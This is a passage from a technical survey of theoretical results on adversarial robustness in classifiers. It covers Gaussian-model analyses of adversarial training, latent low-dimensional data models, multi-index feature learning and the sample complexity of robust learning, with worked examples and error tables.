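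The Gaussian loss is not convex in $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. Ilyas and colleagues rewrite it in terms of $\Sigma^{-1}$ and $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, which makes it convex for any fixed $M$, and then set the derivative to zero at the worst-case $M$. One step is slightly imprecise because the limit on $M$ depends on the learner's $\mu$, so the attacker's choices of $M$ are not quite independent of $\theta$.

*Distributionally Robust Inverse Covariance Estimation* (Nguyen, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2018) closes this gap, although its subject is estimating $\Sigma^{-1}$ reliably from few samples, not adversarial examples. Nguyen and colleagues minimise the worst-case Gaussian loss over all normal distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of the fitted one. This distance is the smallest root-mean-square movement that turns one distribution into the other, so it corresponds to $\varepsilon$. Their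 solution has the same eigenvectors as the data, and its eigenvalues are the reciprocals of the whole-input eigenvalues below, with their multiplier equal to $L$. They also prove that the solution is unique and holds at every radius, whereas Ilyas and colleagues prove theirs only for radii below some unspecified bound.

Mądry and colleagues used Danskin's theorem to justify training neural networks on worst-case inputs, arguing that a step against the gradient at a worst perturbation lowers the robust loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* gives a counterexample in which such a step raises the loss, whatever the learning rate. This can happen when several perturbations are equally bad. For example, $f(a,b)=2|a|+b$ is the maximum of $2za+b$ over $z$ between −1 and 1, and at the origin every $z$ attains that maximum. The gradient at $z=1$ is $(2,1)$, but a step of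 $t$ times $(-2,-1)$ raises $f$ by $3t$, although lowering $b$ alone would reduce it. The Gaussian derivation avoids this problem because it uses the theorem only to recognise a minimum, not to choose a step.

### The learned variances

The attacker stretches the cloud of inputs symmetrically about its centre, so the learner still finds the true mean. The learned variances have to match the attacked data. Write $\hat\lambda_i$ for the learned variance along component $i$. The attacker multiplies that component by $1+1/(L\hat\lambda_i-1)$, so a matching fit requires

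$$\sqrt{\hat\lambda_i}=\sqrt{\lambda_i}\left(1+\frac{1}{L\hat\lambda_i-1}\right)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \hat\lambda_i-\sqrt{\lambda_i\hat\lambda_i}-\frac1L=0$$

This is a quadratic equation in $\sqrt{\hat\lambda_i}$, and its positive root gives

$$\frac{\hat\lambda_i}{\lambda_i}=\frac12+\frac{1}{L\lambda_i}+\sqrt{\frac14+\frac{1}{L\lambda_i}}$$

Training against attacks on the top $q$ principal components applies this factor for $i\le q$ and leaves the other variances alone. Whole-input training applies it to every $i$. Ilyas and colleagues write the whole-input case as a single matrix equation:

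$$\hat\Sigma=\frac12\Sigma+\frac1L I+\sqrt{\frac1L\Sigma+\frac14\Sigma^2}$$

The factor depends only on $L\lambda_i$ and grows quickly as the variance shrinks. A variance of $10/L$ grows by 19%, one of $1/L$ grows 2.6-fold, and one of $0.1/L$ grows nearly 14-fold. In absolute terms, every variance gains between $1/L$ and $2/L$, with larger variances gaining slightly more. Adversarial training therefore amplifies small eigenvalues most only in relative terms, but the decision rule depends on these relative changes.

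The equation also has a simple reading in standard deviations. The learned standard deviation is the true one plus the root-mean-square distance the attacker moves inputs along that component, and this distance is $1/(L\sqrt{\hat\lambda_i})$. Adding up the squares gives the link between the price and the radius:

$$\varepsilon L=\sqrt{\sum_i\frac{1}{\hat\lambda_i}}$$

where the sum runs over the attacked components. For small radii $L$ is thus proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. The range printed in Ilyas and colleagues' theorem implies $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, another effect of the missing square in their radius equation.

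Nguyen and colleagues prove that as the radius of a whole-input attack grows, the learned variances keep their order and the ratio of the largest to the smallest falls steadily towards 1. Ilyas and colleagues describe what the classifier learns as a blend of two ways of measuring distance, the data's and the attacker's. They suggest viewing robust training as a prior on which features the classifier may rely on heavily.

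These formulas describe the equilibrium between the attacker and the classifier, but Balcan and colleagues showed that alternating between attacking and refitting may never reach it. In the likelihood model, this process can converge quickly. With true variances of 1 and 0.04, a whole-input attack, and an average radius of 0.249, the learned standard deviation on the second axis is 0.448, 0.422, 0.434 and 0.431 after successive rounds, approaching 0.432. When one round overshoots, the attacker perturbs the second axis less in the next, which corrects the overshoot.

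### From variances to clean error

The classifier labels $x$ by the sign of $\mu^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}x$, so its weight on component $i$ is $\mu_i/\hat\lambda_i$. Only the ratios between weights affect the labels. Whole-input training therefore leaves the decision rule unchanged exactly when all the components on which the class means differ have the same variance. Kumano gives the same condition for an attacker who tries to cause mistakes. Top-component training can also change the rule because it shrinks the weights inside the subspace relative to those outside.

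The earlier two-dimensional example has means $\pm(1.5,\,0.3)$ and variances 1 and 0.04. With $1/L=0.1$, the factor is $0.5+0.1+\sqrt{0.35}=1.19$ for the first axis and $0.5+2.5+\sqrt{2.75}=4.66$ for the second, which raises the second variance from 0.04 to 0.186. Whole-input training gives weights of (1.26, 1.61), compared with (1.5, 7.5) for ordinary training. The mean margin is 2.37 and its standard deviation on clean data is 1.30, so the clean error is $\Phi(-1.825)$, or 3.4%. Top-component training gives weights of (1.26, 7.5) and a clean error of 1.7%, almost the same as after ordinary training.

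Both kinds of training inflate the first variance by the same factor here because they share the same $L$, so the entire difference in clean error comes from the second axis. At this shared $L$, the whole-input attacker moves inputs by a root-mean-square distance of 0.249, compared with 0.092 for the top-component attacker. To compare attacks of equal size, the table also includes two fits against single-axis attacks with a root-mean-square size of 0.249. Its last two columns give the error under the most damaging attack when every perturbation is limited to 0.249.

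| Trained against | Average size | Learned variances | Clean error (%) | First-axis attack (%) | Whole-input attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 1, 0.04 | 1.69 | 2.59 | 11.1 |
| First axis, 1/L = 0.1 | 0.092 | 1.19, 0.04 | 1.73 | 2.54 | 12.6 |
| First axis | 0.249 | 1.56, 0.04 | 1.91 | 2.63 | 15.5 |
| Second axis | 0.249 | 1, 0.20 | 3.89 | 6.4 | 7.8 |
| Whole input, 1/L = 0.1 | 0.249 | 1.19, 0.19 | 3.40 | 5.7 | 7.6 |

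When the attacks are the same size, top-component training still raises clean error by only 0.2 points, compared with 1.7 for whole-input training. But like the best rule against a first-axis attack, top-component training also raises whole-input robust error, in this case from 11.1% to 15.5%.

The value $L=10$ would have been too low for the attack on a fixed density in the previous section, where $L$ had to exceed $1/0.04=25$. Once training has widened the second variance to 0.186, $L$ only has to exceed $1/0.186\approx 5.4$. The same $L$ can therefore correspond to very different attacks before and after training, so it is safer to compare radii.

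Ilyas and colleagues also derive a result about the direction of the weights, which for a linear classifier is also the direction of the gradient with respect to the input. For the least favourable class mean, the cosine of the angle between the weights and $\mu$ is $2\sqrt\kappa/(1+\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest learned variance. In the example, whole-input training lowers $\kappa$ from 25 to 6.4, which reduces this worst-case angle from 67 to 47 degrees. For the example's own mean, the angle falls from 67 to 41 degrees. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that this closer alignment may explain why the gradients of robust image networks look more meaningful to people. Top-component training slightly increases the angle, to 69 degrees.

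### Latent training can leave every label unchanged

For latent-space attacks, Xiao and colleagues obtain

$$\hat\lambda_i=\frac{\lambda_i'}{2}+\frac{\lambda_i-\sigma^2}{L}+\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_i'^2}{4}+\frac{\lambda_i'(\lambda_i-\sigma^2)}{L}}\qquad(i\le q)$$

and $\hat\lambda_i=\lambda_i'$ for the remaining components, where $\lambda_i'$ is the variance after encoding and decoding and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. If the data lie exactly in a $q$-dimensional subspace, then $\sigma^2=0$ and $\lambda_i'=\lambda_i$, and the formula reduces to

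$$\frac{\hat\lambda_i}{\lambda_i}=\frac12+\frac1L+\sqrt{\frac14+\frac1L}$$

Xiao and colleagues conclude that latent training amplifies the largest $q$ eigenvalues. Such data has only $q$ eigenvalues, and latent training amplifies each by the same factor $g$.

The following argument is deduced from the paper's formula and is not a result in the paper. If the class means lie in the same subspace as the data, the learned covariance is $g\Sigma$, and the new weights are the old ones divided by $g$. Dividing every weight by the same positive number never changes the sign of the total, so the classifier assigns every input the same label as before. Clean accuracy therefore stays the same, and so does robust error under any attack, because the old and new classifiers also agree on every perturbed input.

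Adversarial training nevertheless improves the likelihood under attack. Let the data fill two dimensions with variances 1 and 0.04, and let $1/L=0.1$, which corresponds to an average latent radius of 0.13. Both variances grow by 19%. Before training, the attack raises the loss by 0.192 above its clean value. After training, the attacked loss is 0.175 above that original clean value, and the loss on clean inputs has risen by 0.015. Judged by the loss alone, the model appears modestly more robust and slightly worse on clean inputs, but no label has changed.

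The training brings no gain because the ordinary weights already minimise the error under latent-space attacks on this kind of data.

The result requires the data to fill the subspace exactly. If the data in the two-dimensional example are encoded as one number and the decoder adds noise back, then at $1/L=0.1$ the first variance grows by 18% and the second stays at 0.04. This changes the rule, but the clean error is 1.73%, the same as with first-axis training at that $L$. If the decoder adds no noise, the theorem gives no classifier, because the learned variance in the discarded direction is zero and so $\hat\Sigma$ has no inverse.

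### An attacker with no interest in the other class

The main limitation of these results is that the attacker only makes inputs improbable for their own class and doesn't try to move them toward the other class. The learned variances therefore don't depend on $\mu$.

This does less harm than one might expect under whole-input attacks, because likelihood training produces a rule similar in shape to the best one. The best rule against an attacker who tries to cause mistakes adds a constant $\tau$ to every variance, while likelihood training adds between $1/L$ and $2/L$. At a radius of 0.249, the best rule in the example has a clean error of 2.95% and a robust error of 7.5%. Likelihood training has a clean error of 3.40% and a robust error of 7.6%, so it is nearly as robust but less accurate on clean inputs.

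The resemblance weakens when the classes are farther apart. With means ten times as large, the best rule for the same radius is almost the same as the ordinary one, because few inputs are within the attacker's reach. Its second weight is 4.6 times the first, compared with 5 for ordinary training. Likelihood training still lowers the ratio to 1.3.

Likelihood training against a subspace attack can increase the classifier's error under that same attack. In the table, training against the first axis at size 0.249 raises the error under a first-axis attack slightly, from 2.59% to 2.63%. To defend against a small attack of radius $\varepsilon$ along one axis, the classifier should shrink its weight on that axis by the fraction $\varepsilon/\mu_1$. Likelihood training shrinks it by about $2\varepsilon/\sqrt{\lambda_1}$, which in the example is three times the right amount. For small radii, this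 excess shrinkage causes more error under the attack than no adversarial training whenever the class mean is more than one standard deviation from zero along the attacked axis.

### Does whole-input training ignore on-manifold attacks?

Xiao and colleagues conclude from their theorems that ordinary adversarial training focuses on off-manifold directions and "ignores" on-manifold examples. They use this to explain why adversarially trained networks do badly against on-manifold attacks, and they report related shifts in the eigenvalues of image data.

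If the data have many low-variance directions, the claim is a fair description of where this attacker moves inputs. For example, if one component has variance 1, a thousand have almost no variance, and the average radius is 0.249, then the multiplier is about 16,000 and whole-input training raises the large variance by about 0.01%. With only two dimensions, "ignores" is too strong. The first axis receives about 1% of the perturbation's average squared length before training and 14% afterwards, because training increases the second variance, which makes the first axis a relatively better direction to attack.

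The argument linking this to classification errors is weaker. Whole-input training makes the example's classifier more vulnerable along the first axis, where the error under attack rises from 2.6% to 5.7%. The error rises because the classifier relies much less on the second axis and so has to rely more on the first. Neglect of the first axis is a poor explanation, since training on that axis directly doesn't help.

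Latent-space attacks on data that fill their subspace show this more clearly, because the robust error at a given radius then depends only on the clean error. At $1/L=0.1$, whole-input training raises the clean error from 1.7% to 3.4%, and this alone raises the error under a latent attack of radius 0.1 from 2.2% to 4.2%. This fits the view in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalisation, meaning ordinary accuracy on new inputs. On that view, the way to resist on-manifold attacks is to build a more accurate classifier.

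On CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues found that latent training raised a network's accuracy under latent-space attack from 3.41% to 26.66%, whereas the idealised model predicts no change. The gain could arise because an image network isn't linear, because its generator is imperfect, or because its training minimises a classification loss.

The closed-form solutions also assume that the learner reaches the optimum, but *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* points out that gradient descent learns low-variance directions slowly. If the high-variance directions alone can't separate the classes, robustness depends on learning the low-variance ones well, and the network remains vulnerable if training stops too early. On this account, these off-manifold directions need more attention in training, which is nearly the opposite of the advice that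 Xiao and colleagues draw from the Gaussian model.

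## Data near a low-dimensional surface

Two papers reach seemingly conflicting results about data that occupy only a few of the available dimensions. Javanmard and Mehrabi (2021), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, prove that such structure can make the tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy fade away. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, prove that the unused dimensions make ordinarily trained networks easier to attack. Either result could plausibly apply to photographs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, but Haldar and colleagues estimate that the images vary locally in only about 9 to 32 directions. Both papers allow attacks that leave the data surface, and both measure harm by classification errors rather than by the likelihood loss that becomes infinite off the surface.

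### The latent-variable model

Javanmard and Mehrabi start from a latent variable $z$, a list of $k$ numbers that the learner never sees. The learner sees a longer input with $d>k$ coordinates:

$$x=\varphi(Wz)$$

The $d\times k$ matrix $W$ has full rank, so different values of $z$ give different inputs. The function $\varphi$ acts on each coordinate separately, and its slope is at least some constant $c>0$ everywhere. The inputs lie on a $k$-dimensional surface, which is flat if $\varphi$ is the identity and usually curved otherwise.

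The labels are generated in one of two ways. In the Gaussian-mixture version, $y=+1$ has probability $\pi$ and $z\sim N(y\mu,I_k)$. In the generalized linear version, $z\sim N(0,I_k)$ and the label is $+1$ with probability $f(\beta^\top z)$, where $f$ is an increasing function such as the logistic curve. In both versions, the best clean rule recovers $z$ from $x$ and compares a weighted sum of its entries with a threshold. For the mixture, it predicts $+1$ when $\mu^\top z>\frac12\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$.

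### The theorem and its proof

Suppose the attacker has an ℓp radius $\varepsilon_p$ with $p\ge2$. Javanmard and Mehrabi prove, for both versions, that the boundary error of the best clean rule tends to zero as $d$ grows, provided that

$$\frac{\varepsilon_p\,d^{\frac12-\frac1p}}{\sigma_{\min}(W)}\to0$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ is the smallest singular value of $W$, the smallest factor by which $W$ stretches any latent direction. The power of $d$ is $d^0 = 1$ for ℓ2 attacks and $\sqrt d$ for ℓ∞ attacks.

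A small boundary error also limits the loss of clean accuracy. The robust Bayes classifier's clean error is at most its robust error, which is at most the robust error of the best clean rule. That rule's robust error is the lowest clean error plus its boundary error, so the loss can't exceed that boundary error.

The proof for the mixture and an ℓ2 attack is short. On clean inputs $\mu^\top z$ equals $v^\top\varphi^{-1}(x)$, where $v=W(W^\top W)^{-1}\mu$. Because $\varphi$ has slope at least $c$, moving $x$ by $\varepsilon$ moves $\varphi^{-1}(x)$ by at most $\varepsilon/c$, and so changes the score by at most $\varepsilon\|v\|/c$. The attacker can therefore flip a correct label only if the score lies within that distance of the threshold. Within each class the score is Gaussian with standard deviation $\|\mu\|$, so its density never exceeds $1/(\sqrt{2\pi}\|\mu\|)$. Multiplying the width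 of the vulnerable strip by this density gives

$$B_\varepsilon\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon\|v\|}{c\sqrt{2\pi}\,\|\mu\|}\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{c\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma_{\min}(W)}$$

The second inequality holds because $\|v\|\le\|\mu\|/\sigma_{\min}(W)$. For other norms, an ℓp ball of radius $\varepsilon_p$ fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius $\varepsilon_p d^{1/2-1/p}$. The proof for the generalized linear model follows the same steps, but counts inputs on both sides of the threshold regardless of their label, which doubles the bound.

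### Low dimension or a stronger signal?

The ratio $d/k$ appears in an example rather than in the theorem itself. In the example, $\varphi$ is the identity, every row of $W$ has length 1, and all the singular values are equal, so each must be $\sqrt{d/k}$. $W$ therefore stretches every latent direction by $\sqrt{d/k}$. As $d/k$ grows, the classes move apart while the attacker's ℓ2 radius stays fixed, so the boundary error vanishes.

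The two-dimensional example from earlier sections, with means $\pm(1.5,\,0.3)$ and variances 1 and 0.04, can distinguish between the two explanations. The table shows how the effect of a whole-input ℓ2 attack of radius 0.3 changes when the two numbers are turned into an input with more coordinates or larger values. The lowest possible clean error is 1.69% in every row.

| Input | $d/k$ | Boundary error of best clean rule (points) | Clean-accuracy cost (points) |
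|---|---|---|---|
| The two numbers | 1 | 13.2 | 1.75 |
| Plus 16 coordinates that are always zero | 9 | 13.2 | 1.75 |
| Each number copied nine times | 9 | 2.2 | 0.15 |
| The two numbers, multiplied by three | 1 | 2.2 | 0.15 |

Adding blank coordinates raises $d/k$ to 9 and changes nothing. Copying each number nine times triples every distance, and has exactly the same effect as tripling the numbers without adding any dimensions. The benefit here comes entirely from signal strength relative to $\varepsilon$. (The theorem's bound on the boundary error is loose in this example, at 60 points for the first two rows and 20 for the others.)

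Low dimension does help if the total amount of variation is fixed. In Javanmard and Mehrabi's example, each input coordinate has variance 1 within a class, so the total is $d$ for every $k$, and fewer latent directions means more variation along each. That could be a fair way to compare sets of images with the same number of pixels and similar contrast, but it describes images with a blank border poorly.

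For ℓ∞ attacks, even this benefit mostly disappears. Substituting $\sigma_{\min}(W)=\sqrt{d/k}$ into the condition gives $\varepsilon_\infty\sqrt k\to0$, which does not depend on $d$. For example, if $k=1$ and $W$ is a column of ones, every input coordinate is a copy of $z$, so an attacker who shifts each coordinate by $\varepsilon$ shifts $z$ by $\varepsilon$, whatever the value of $d$.

### Which classifiers benefit

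Javanmard and Mehrabi show that a strong signal doesn't protect every classifier. Their example classifies by the sign of the first input coordinate alone, in a balanced mixture with a random mean and rows of $W$ of length 1. Their lower bound on its boundary error simplifies to $\Phi(\varepsilon/\sqrt2)-\frac12$, which is 26 percentage points at $\varepsilon=1$ for any $k$ and $d$. The signal in the other coordinates doesn't help because the classifier doesn't use them.

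Adversarial training lets a linear classifier do better without knowing $W$. When $\varphi$ is the identity, the data lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace. Any part of the weight vector perpendicular to that subspace leaves the clean margin unchanged but increases $\varepsilon\|w\|$, the amount an ℓ2 attack subtracts from the margin. Removing that part therefore always lowers a strictly decreasing loss, so adversarial training sets it to zero. Under the same condition on $\sigma_{\min}(W)$, the trained classifier's boundary error tends to zero.

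Javanmard and Mehrabi say that models trained this way are robust and generalise well, but the theorem covers only the boundary error. With few examples, the trained model could rely on a poor direction inside the subspace and have a small boundary error but a large clean error. In simulations with 100 input dimensions and 300 examples, the boundary error fell as $d/k$ rose. It fell even when $\varphi$ was the hyperbolic tangent, whose slope approaches zero, so a minimum slope is probably not essential.

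They also fitted mixtures of low-dimensional Gaussians to handwritten 0s and 6s, generated new images from the fitted models, and attacked the best clean rule for those models. For one sampled 6 from each model, the rule failed at ℓ2 radii of 22.6, 11 and 7 when the latent dimension was 1, 10 and 100. The radius fell as the latent dimension rose, as predicted, but 22.6 is a very large perturbation, since an all-black and an all-white image are only 28 apart. They computed the attacks against a separately trained neural network instead of the rule itself, so smaller attacks may well succeed.

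### What ordinary training finds

Nothing comparable drives the perpendicular weights to zero in ordinary training. Suppose the first coordinate follows $N(y,1)$ and all the others are always zero. Logistic regression with unlimited data ends with a weight of 2 on the first coordinate. It never changes the other weights, because each gradient step is a combination of inputs, which are zero in those coordinates. The clean error is 15.9% whatever those weights are. But under an ℓ2 attack of radius 0.5, the robust error is 30.9% if those weights started at zero, 33.0% if their initial ℓ2 norm was 1, and 54.7% if it was 4.

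So one classifier can have both the lowest clean error and the lowest robust error, but ordinary training may not find it. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves a version of this for small neural networks whose first layer is trained on data in a linear subspace. With $g=d-k$ unused directions, the predicted label can be flipped by a perturbation perpendicular to the data, with length at most proportional to $\sqrt{d/g}$ times the network's output. The same perturbation works for many inputs. Smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights reduce the problem, as they would in the linear example. The theorem requires far more unused directions than neurons, and for inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image it covers networks with at most eight hidden neurons.

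Haldar and colleagues object that this effect disappears if training runs to convergence, because the useful weights keep growing and the leftover ones become negligible by comparison. This is true when the network can fit every training label. In the example above, the classes overlap, so the useful weight stops growing at 2 and the leftover weights still matter however long training runs.

Their own model has a different source of vulnerability, which survives convergence. The data come in $m$ clusters, each with its own label:

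$$x=Mz+\zeta_r+\omega$$

The columns of $M$ are perpendicular and have length 1, so the signal doesn't get stronger as $d$ grows. All members of cluster $r$ share a random shift $\zeta_r$, whose coordinates have variance $t^2$, and $\omega$ is small noise. The first-layer weights of a converged two-layer network are combinations of training inputs, so they contain the shifts too. On clean inputs from one cluster, a shift adds the same constant every time, like a bias term. An attacker can change that constant by moving the input along the shift.

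Haldar and colleagues prove that the network labels typical clean inputs correctly with probability at least $1-2e^{-d/16}$. They also prove that, with high probability, a perturbation outside the signal subspace flips the label, with size at most of order

$$\|\delta\|_2\sim\frac{k}{\rho\,t\sqrt{mg}},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\sim\frac{k\sqrt{\log g}}{\rho\,t\,g}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of clusters that have the rarer label. Their assumptions keep $t^2$ to at most order $k/d$. If it is of that order, the ℓ2 size levels off as $g$ grows, at about the size of an attack inside the subspace. The ℓ∞ size keeps falling towards zero as long as $k$ grows more slowly than $d$.

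The "unused" directions in this model carry information about the label. A shift identifies the cluster and therefore the label, and the attack moves along a label-weighted sum of the shifts. Each of the many coordinates is only weakly informative, much like the weak features of Tsipras and colleagues. Empty dimensions alone don't produce this kind of vulnerability. If the shifts shrink to zero, the bounds become infinite and the theorem no longer guarantees an attack.

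The theorem's assumptions are also hard to meet. Even with two clusters, one assumption requires $kt^2$ to exceed 2,800. Together with the limit on $t^2$, this means $d$ can grow at most in proportion to $k^2$, so the latent dimension can't stay fixed while the gap grows. Images with a few dozen latent dimensions almost certainly fall outside these assumptions. The case for applying the theorem to images therefore depends on experiments, in which padding or enlarging the images made ordinary networks easier to attack.

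*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) measures the dimension of a network's "perceptual manifold", roughly the set of images the network accepts as belonging to a class. It reports a related pattern across many published image classifiers: the higher that dimension, the closer the set lies to a random starting image.

The two main results are compatible because Javanmard and Mehrabi study whether a good classifier exists, while Haldar and colleagues study what ordinary training produces. Javanmard and Mehrabi also require the signal to grow relative to the radius, whereas Haldar and colleagues keep it fixed. The two papers agree on adversarial training. Haldar and colleagues suggest that it closes the gap because the perturbed examples fill all $d$ dimensions, which is consistent with the proof that an adversarially trained linear classifier drops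 its perpendicular weights.

### Restricting the attacker or the classifier

A defender who has learned the data's subspace can train against a subspace attack or make the classifier ignore everything outside the subspace, for example by projecting each input onto it first. The two defenses give very different protection, because the first assumes that the attacker stays inside the subspace. In a linear classifier with projection $P$, training against a subspace attack subtracts $\varepsilon\|Pw\|$ from the margin but still allows $w$ to have a component outside the subspace. Projecting the input forces $w=Pw$, so even a whole-input attacker can remove at most $\varepsilon\|Pw\|$ from the margin.

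In the two-dimensional example, with the first axis as the subspace and a radius of 0.3, training against a first-axis attack raises the whole-input robust error from 14.9% to 17.8%. A classifier that uses only the first axis lowers this error to 11.5%, but raises the clean error to 6.7%, because the second axis holds half of the information about the label.

Restricting the classifier to the subspace therefore protects it, but discards any information outside the subspace. If the data lie exactly in the subspace, no information is lost. Real data rarely do, so it matters whether projection can still be the best choice when the inputs vary in every direction.

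### Learning the directions first

Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu (2025), in *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions*, give one set of conditions under which it is. In a multi-index model the inputs may fill all $d$ dimensions, but the average outcome depends on only $k$ hidden directions:

$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]=g(Ux)$$

The rows of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and $g$ is any function of $k$ numbers. The paper studies predicting a number $y$ under squared loss, with a whole-input ℓ2 attack. Its key assumption is that $y$ and $Ux$ are jointly independent of the input's remaining components.

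Take any predictor $f$ and average it over those remaining components, $h(u)=\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid Ux=u]$. The theorem states that the averaged predictor is at least as robust:

$$\mathbb{E}\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\big(h(U(x+\delta))-y\big)^2\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\big(f(x+\delta)-y\big)^2$$

If a best robust predictor exists, some function of $Ux$ alone does at least as well.

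The proof shows that $h$, which uses only the hidden directions, does at least as well as $f$ against the unrestricted attacker. Confining the attacker to the hidden directions cannot increase the loss of $f$, and neither can making the attacker choose $\delta$ knowing only $Ux$ and $y$. By independence, the average of $f(x+\delta)$ over the remaining components is $h(U(x+\delta))$, and the squared loss of an average is never more than the average squared loss. So the loss of $f$ against the unrestricted attacker is at least the loss of $h$ against the confined one. Since $h$ ignores the other directions, letting the attacker use them again doesn't increase the loss of $h$. The same steps work for any loss that is convex in the prediction, including the logistic loss used for classification.

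Both the ℓ2 norm and independence matter. Projecting a perturbation onto a subspace never increases its ℓ2 length, but it can increase its largest coordinate, and the paper gives a linear example in which an ℓ∞ attack changes the best direction. In the two-dimensional example, the label on clean data depends on the input only through the direction (1.5, 7.5), so ordinary learning would recover that single direction. But the perpendicular component isn't independent of the label, and the best robust weights point along (1.31, 1.64). Projecting onto the clean direction gives a whole-input robust error of 14.9%, although 8.8% is possible. For two Gaussian classes and a single direction, independence requires the mean to lie along an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, and in that case robustness to ℓ2 attacks already doesn't reduce clean accuracy.

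When the assumption holds, it suggests a more efficient way to train. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues use ordinary training to find the hidden directions with the network's first layer, then adversarially train only the second layer. They prove that the number of examples needed for the second stage doesn't depend on $d$. With Gaussian inputs and an outcome that is a polynomial in one hidden direction, the total number of examples grows in proportion to $d$, apart from logarithmic factors. With several directions and a further condition on the polynomial, it grows like $d^2$. In both cases the growth comes from finding the directions, which ordinary learning also requires.

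The method reduces the dependence on input dimension, but it can still require a lot of data or computation. The sample size that guarantees the second stage will match the best robust predictor in a broad class of smooth functions grows exponentially with $k$, though this isn't the case for polynomials of fixed degree. The guarantees also assume that the second stage solves its min-max problem exactly, which nobody knows how to do efficiently in general.

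Ordinary training is more reliable here than in the example with blank coordinates, because the irrelevant components vary. Weight on them adds noise to the predictions, so removing it lowers the loss. In simulations with 100-dimensional Gaussian inputs, one hidden direction and a radius of 1, starting from the directions found by ordinary training gave a lower robust error than adversarially training every layer from random weights. Every training step used fresh examples, so a shortage of data probably doesn't fully explain the gap. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues leave open what the first layer learns when it is also trained adversarially.

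## Learning from limited data

With unlimited data, the clean accuracy lost to robust training depends only on the class distributions and the attacker. A learner with $n$ examples also has to estimate those distributions, and its estimation errors can lower accuracy far more under attack than on clean inputs. More examples reduce the effect of these errors, but they can't recover the clean accuracy that even the best robust rule loses.

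### One example or 150

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues study a problem where almost all the difficulty comes from estimation. The two classes are spherical Gaussians in $d$ dimensions with means $\pm\theta$. The vector $\theta$ has length $\sqrt d$, so a typical coordinate has size about 1. The noise in each coordinate has standard deviation $\sigma$, which can be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$. A single labelled example $(x,y)$ is then enough to learn a good clean classifier, since the weights $w=yx$ give a clean error of at most 1% with high probability.

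Robustness to an ℓ∞ attack takes many more examples. For radii up to ¼, averaging $y_ix_i$ over a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples brings the robust error down to 1%. With fewer than a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, no learning algorithm does much better than guessing.

Suppose $d$ is 100 million, $\sigma=60$, every coordinate of $\theta$ is 1, and the attack radius is 0.25. A classifier built from one example has a clean error of 0.3%, but it mislabels essentially every input under attack. Averaging 150 examples lowers the error under attack to about 50%, and averaging 200 lowers it to less than one in a million. If the learner knew $\theta$, its error would be practically zero with or without the attack, so the accuracy cost with infinite data is negligible.

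With one example, each weight is 1 plus noise of size 60. On a clean input, the effects of this noise mostly cancel. But the attack removes $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$ from the margin, so a weight that is nearly all noise reduces the margin as much as a useful one of the same size.

The proof that no algorithm can avoid this draws the coordinates of $\theta$ from a standard normal distribution. After $n$ examples, the learner's best guess of $\theta$ has coordinates of typical size $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$. If they are all smaller than $\varepsilon$ in magnitude, the attacker can subtract the whole guess from positive inputs and add it to negative ones. Given the examples, attacked inputs from the two classes then have the same distribution. This one vector works against every classifier that could be trained on those examples. For the same $d$, $\sigma$ and radius, the theorem implies an expected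 robust error of at least 46% after six examples. The gap between six examples and 150 reflects the logarithm by which the two bounds differ.

The need for extra data depends on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues also consider inputs whose coordinates are all $+1$ or $-1$, each slightly more likely to match its class than not. Linear classifiers again need on the order of $\sqrt d$ examples, up to logarithms. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of $+1$ and $-1$ undoes any ℓ∞ attack with a radius below 1, and one example is again enough. In their experiments, a similar step greatly reduced the data needed for handwritten digits, whose pixels are mostly black or white, but made no clear difference on CIFAR-10. Wide separation between the classes also helps. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) gives an upper bound that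 doesn't depend on the dimension when a linear boundary separates the classes by more than the attack radius.

### How fast the excess error shrinks

Dan and colleagues measure the same difficulty by the estimation excess risk, the learned classifier's robust error minus the lowest possible. Their results depend on the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio, which is twice the distance from the attacked class mean to the origin, measured in standard deviations:

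$$r=2\min_{\|z\|\le\varepsilon}\sqrt{(\mu-z)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-z)}$$

The lowest robust error is $\Phi(-r/2)$. For $r$ above some positive constant, they construct a classifier whose excess risk is at most of order

$$r\,e^{-r^2/8}\,\frac dn$$

and prove that no learner can guarantee better than order $e^{-(1/8+o(1))r^2}\,d/n$ over all problems with the same $r$. The $o(1)$ term vanishes as $r$ grows, so the two bounds nearly match.

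The classifier replaces $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ in the formula for the best robust rule with the sample mean of $y_ix_i$ and the sample covariance. These estimates are off by about $\sqrt{d/n}$, but the excess risk is of order $d/n$. This is because the robust error is at its minimum at the true weights, so a small deviation from them raises it roughly in proportion to the square of the deviation.

The lower bound uses an attacker who moves the class means to $\pm(\mu-z)$, which brings the classes closer together. Learning to classify well under attack is at least as hard as ordinary learning on these closer classes, and statisticians already had a lower bound for that ordinary problem.

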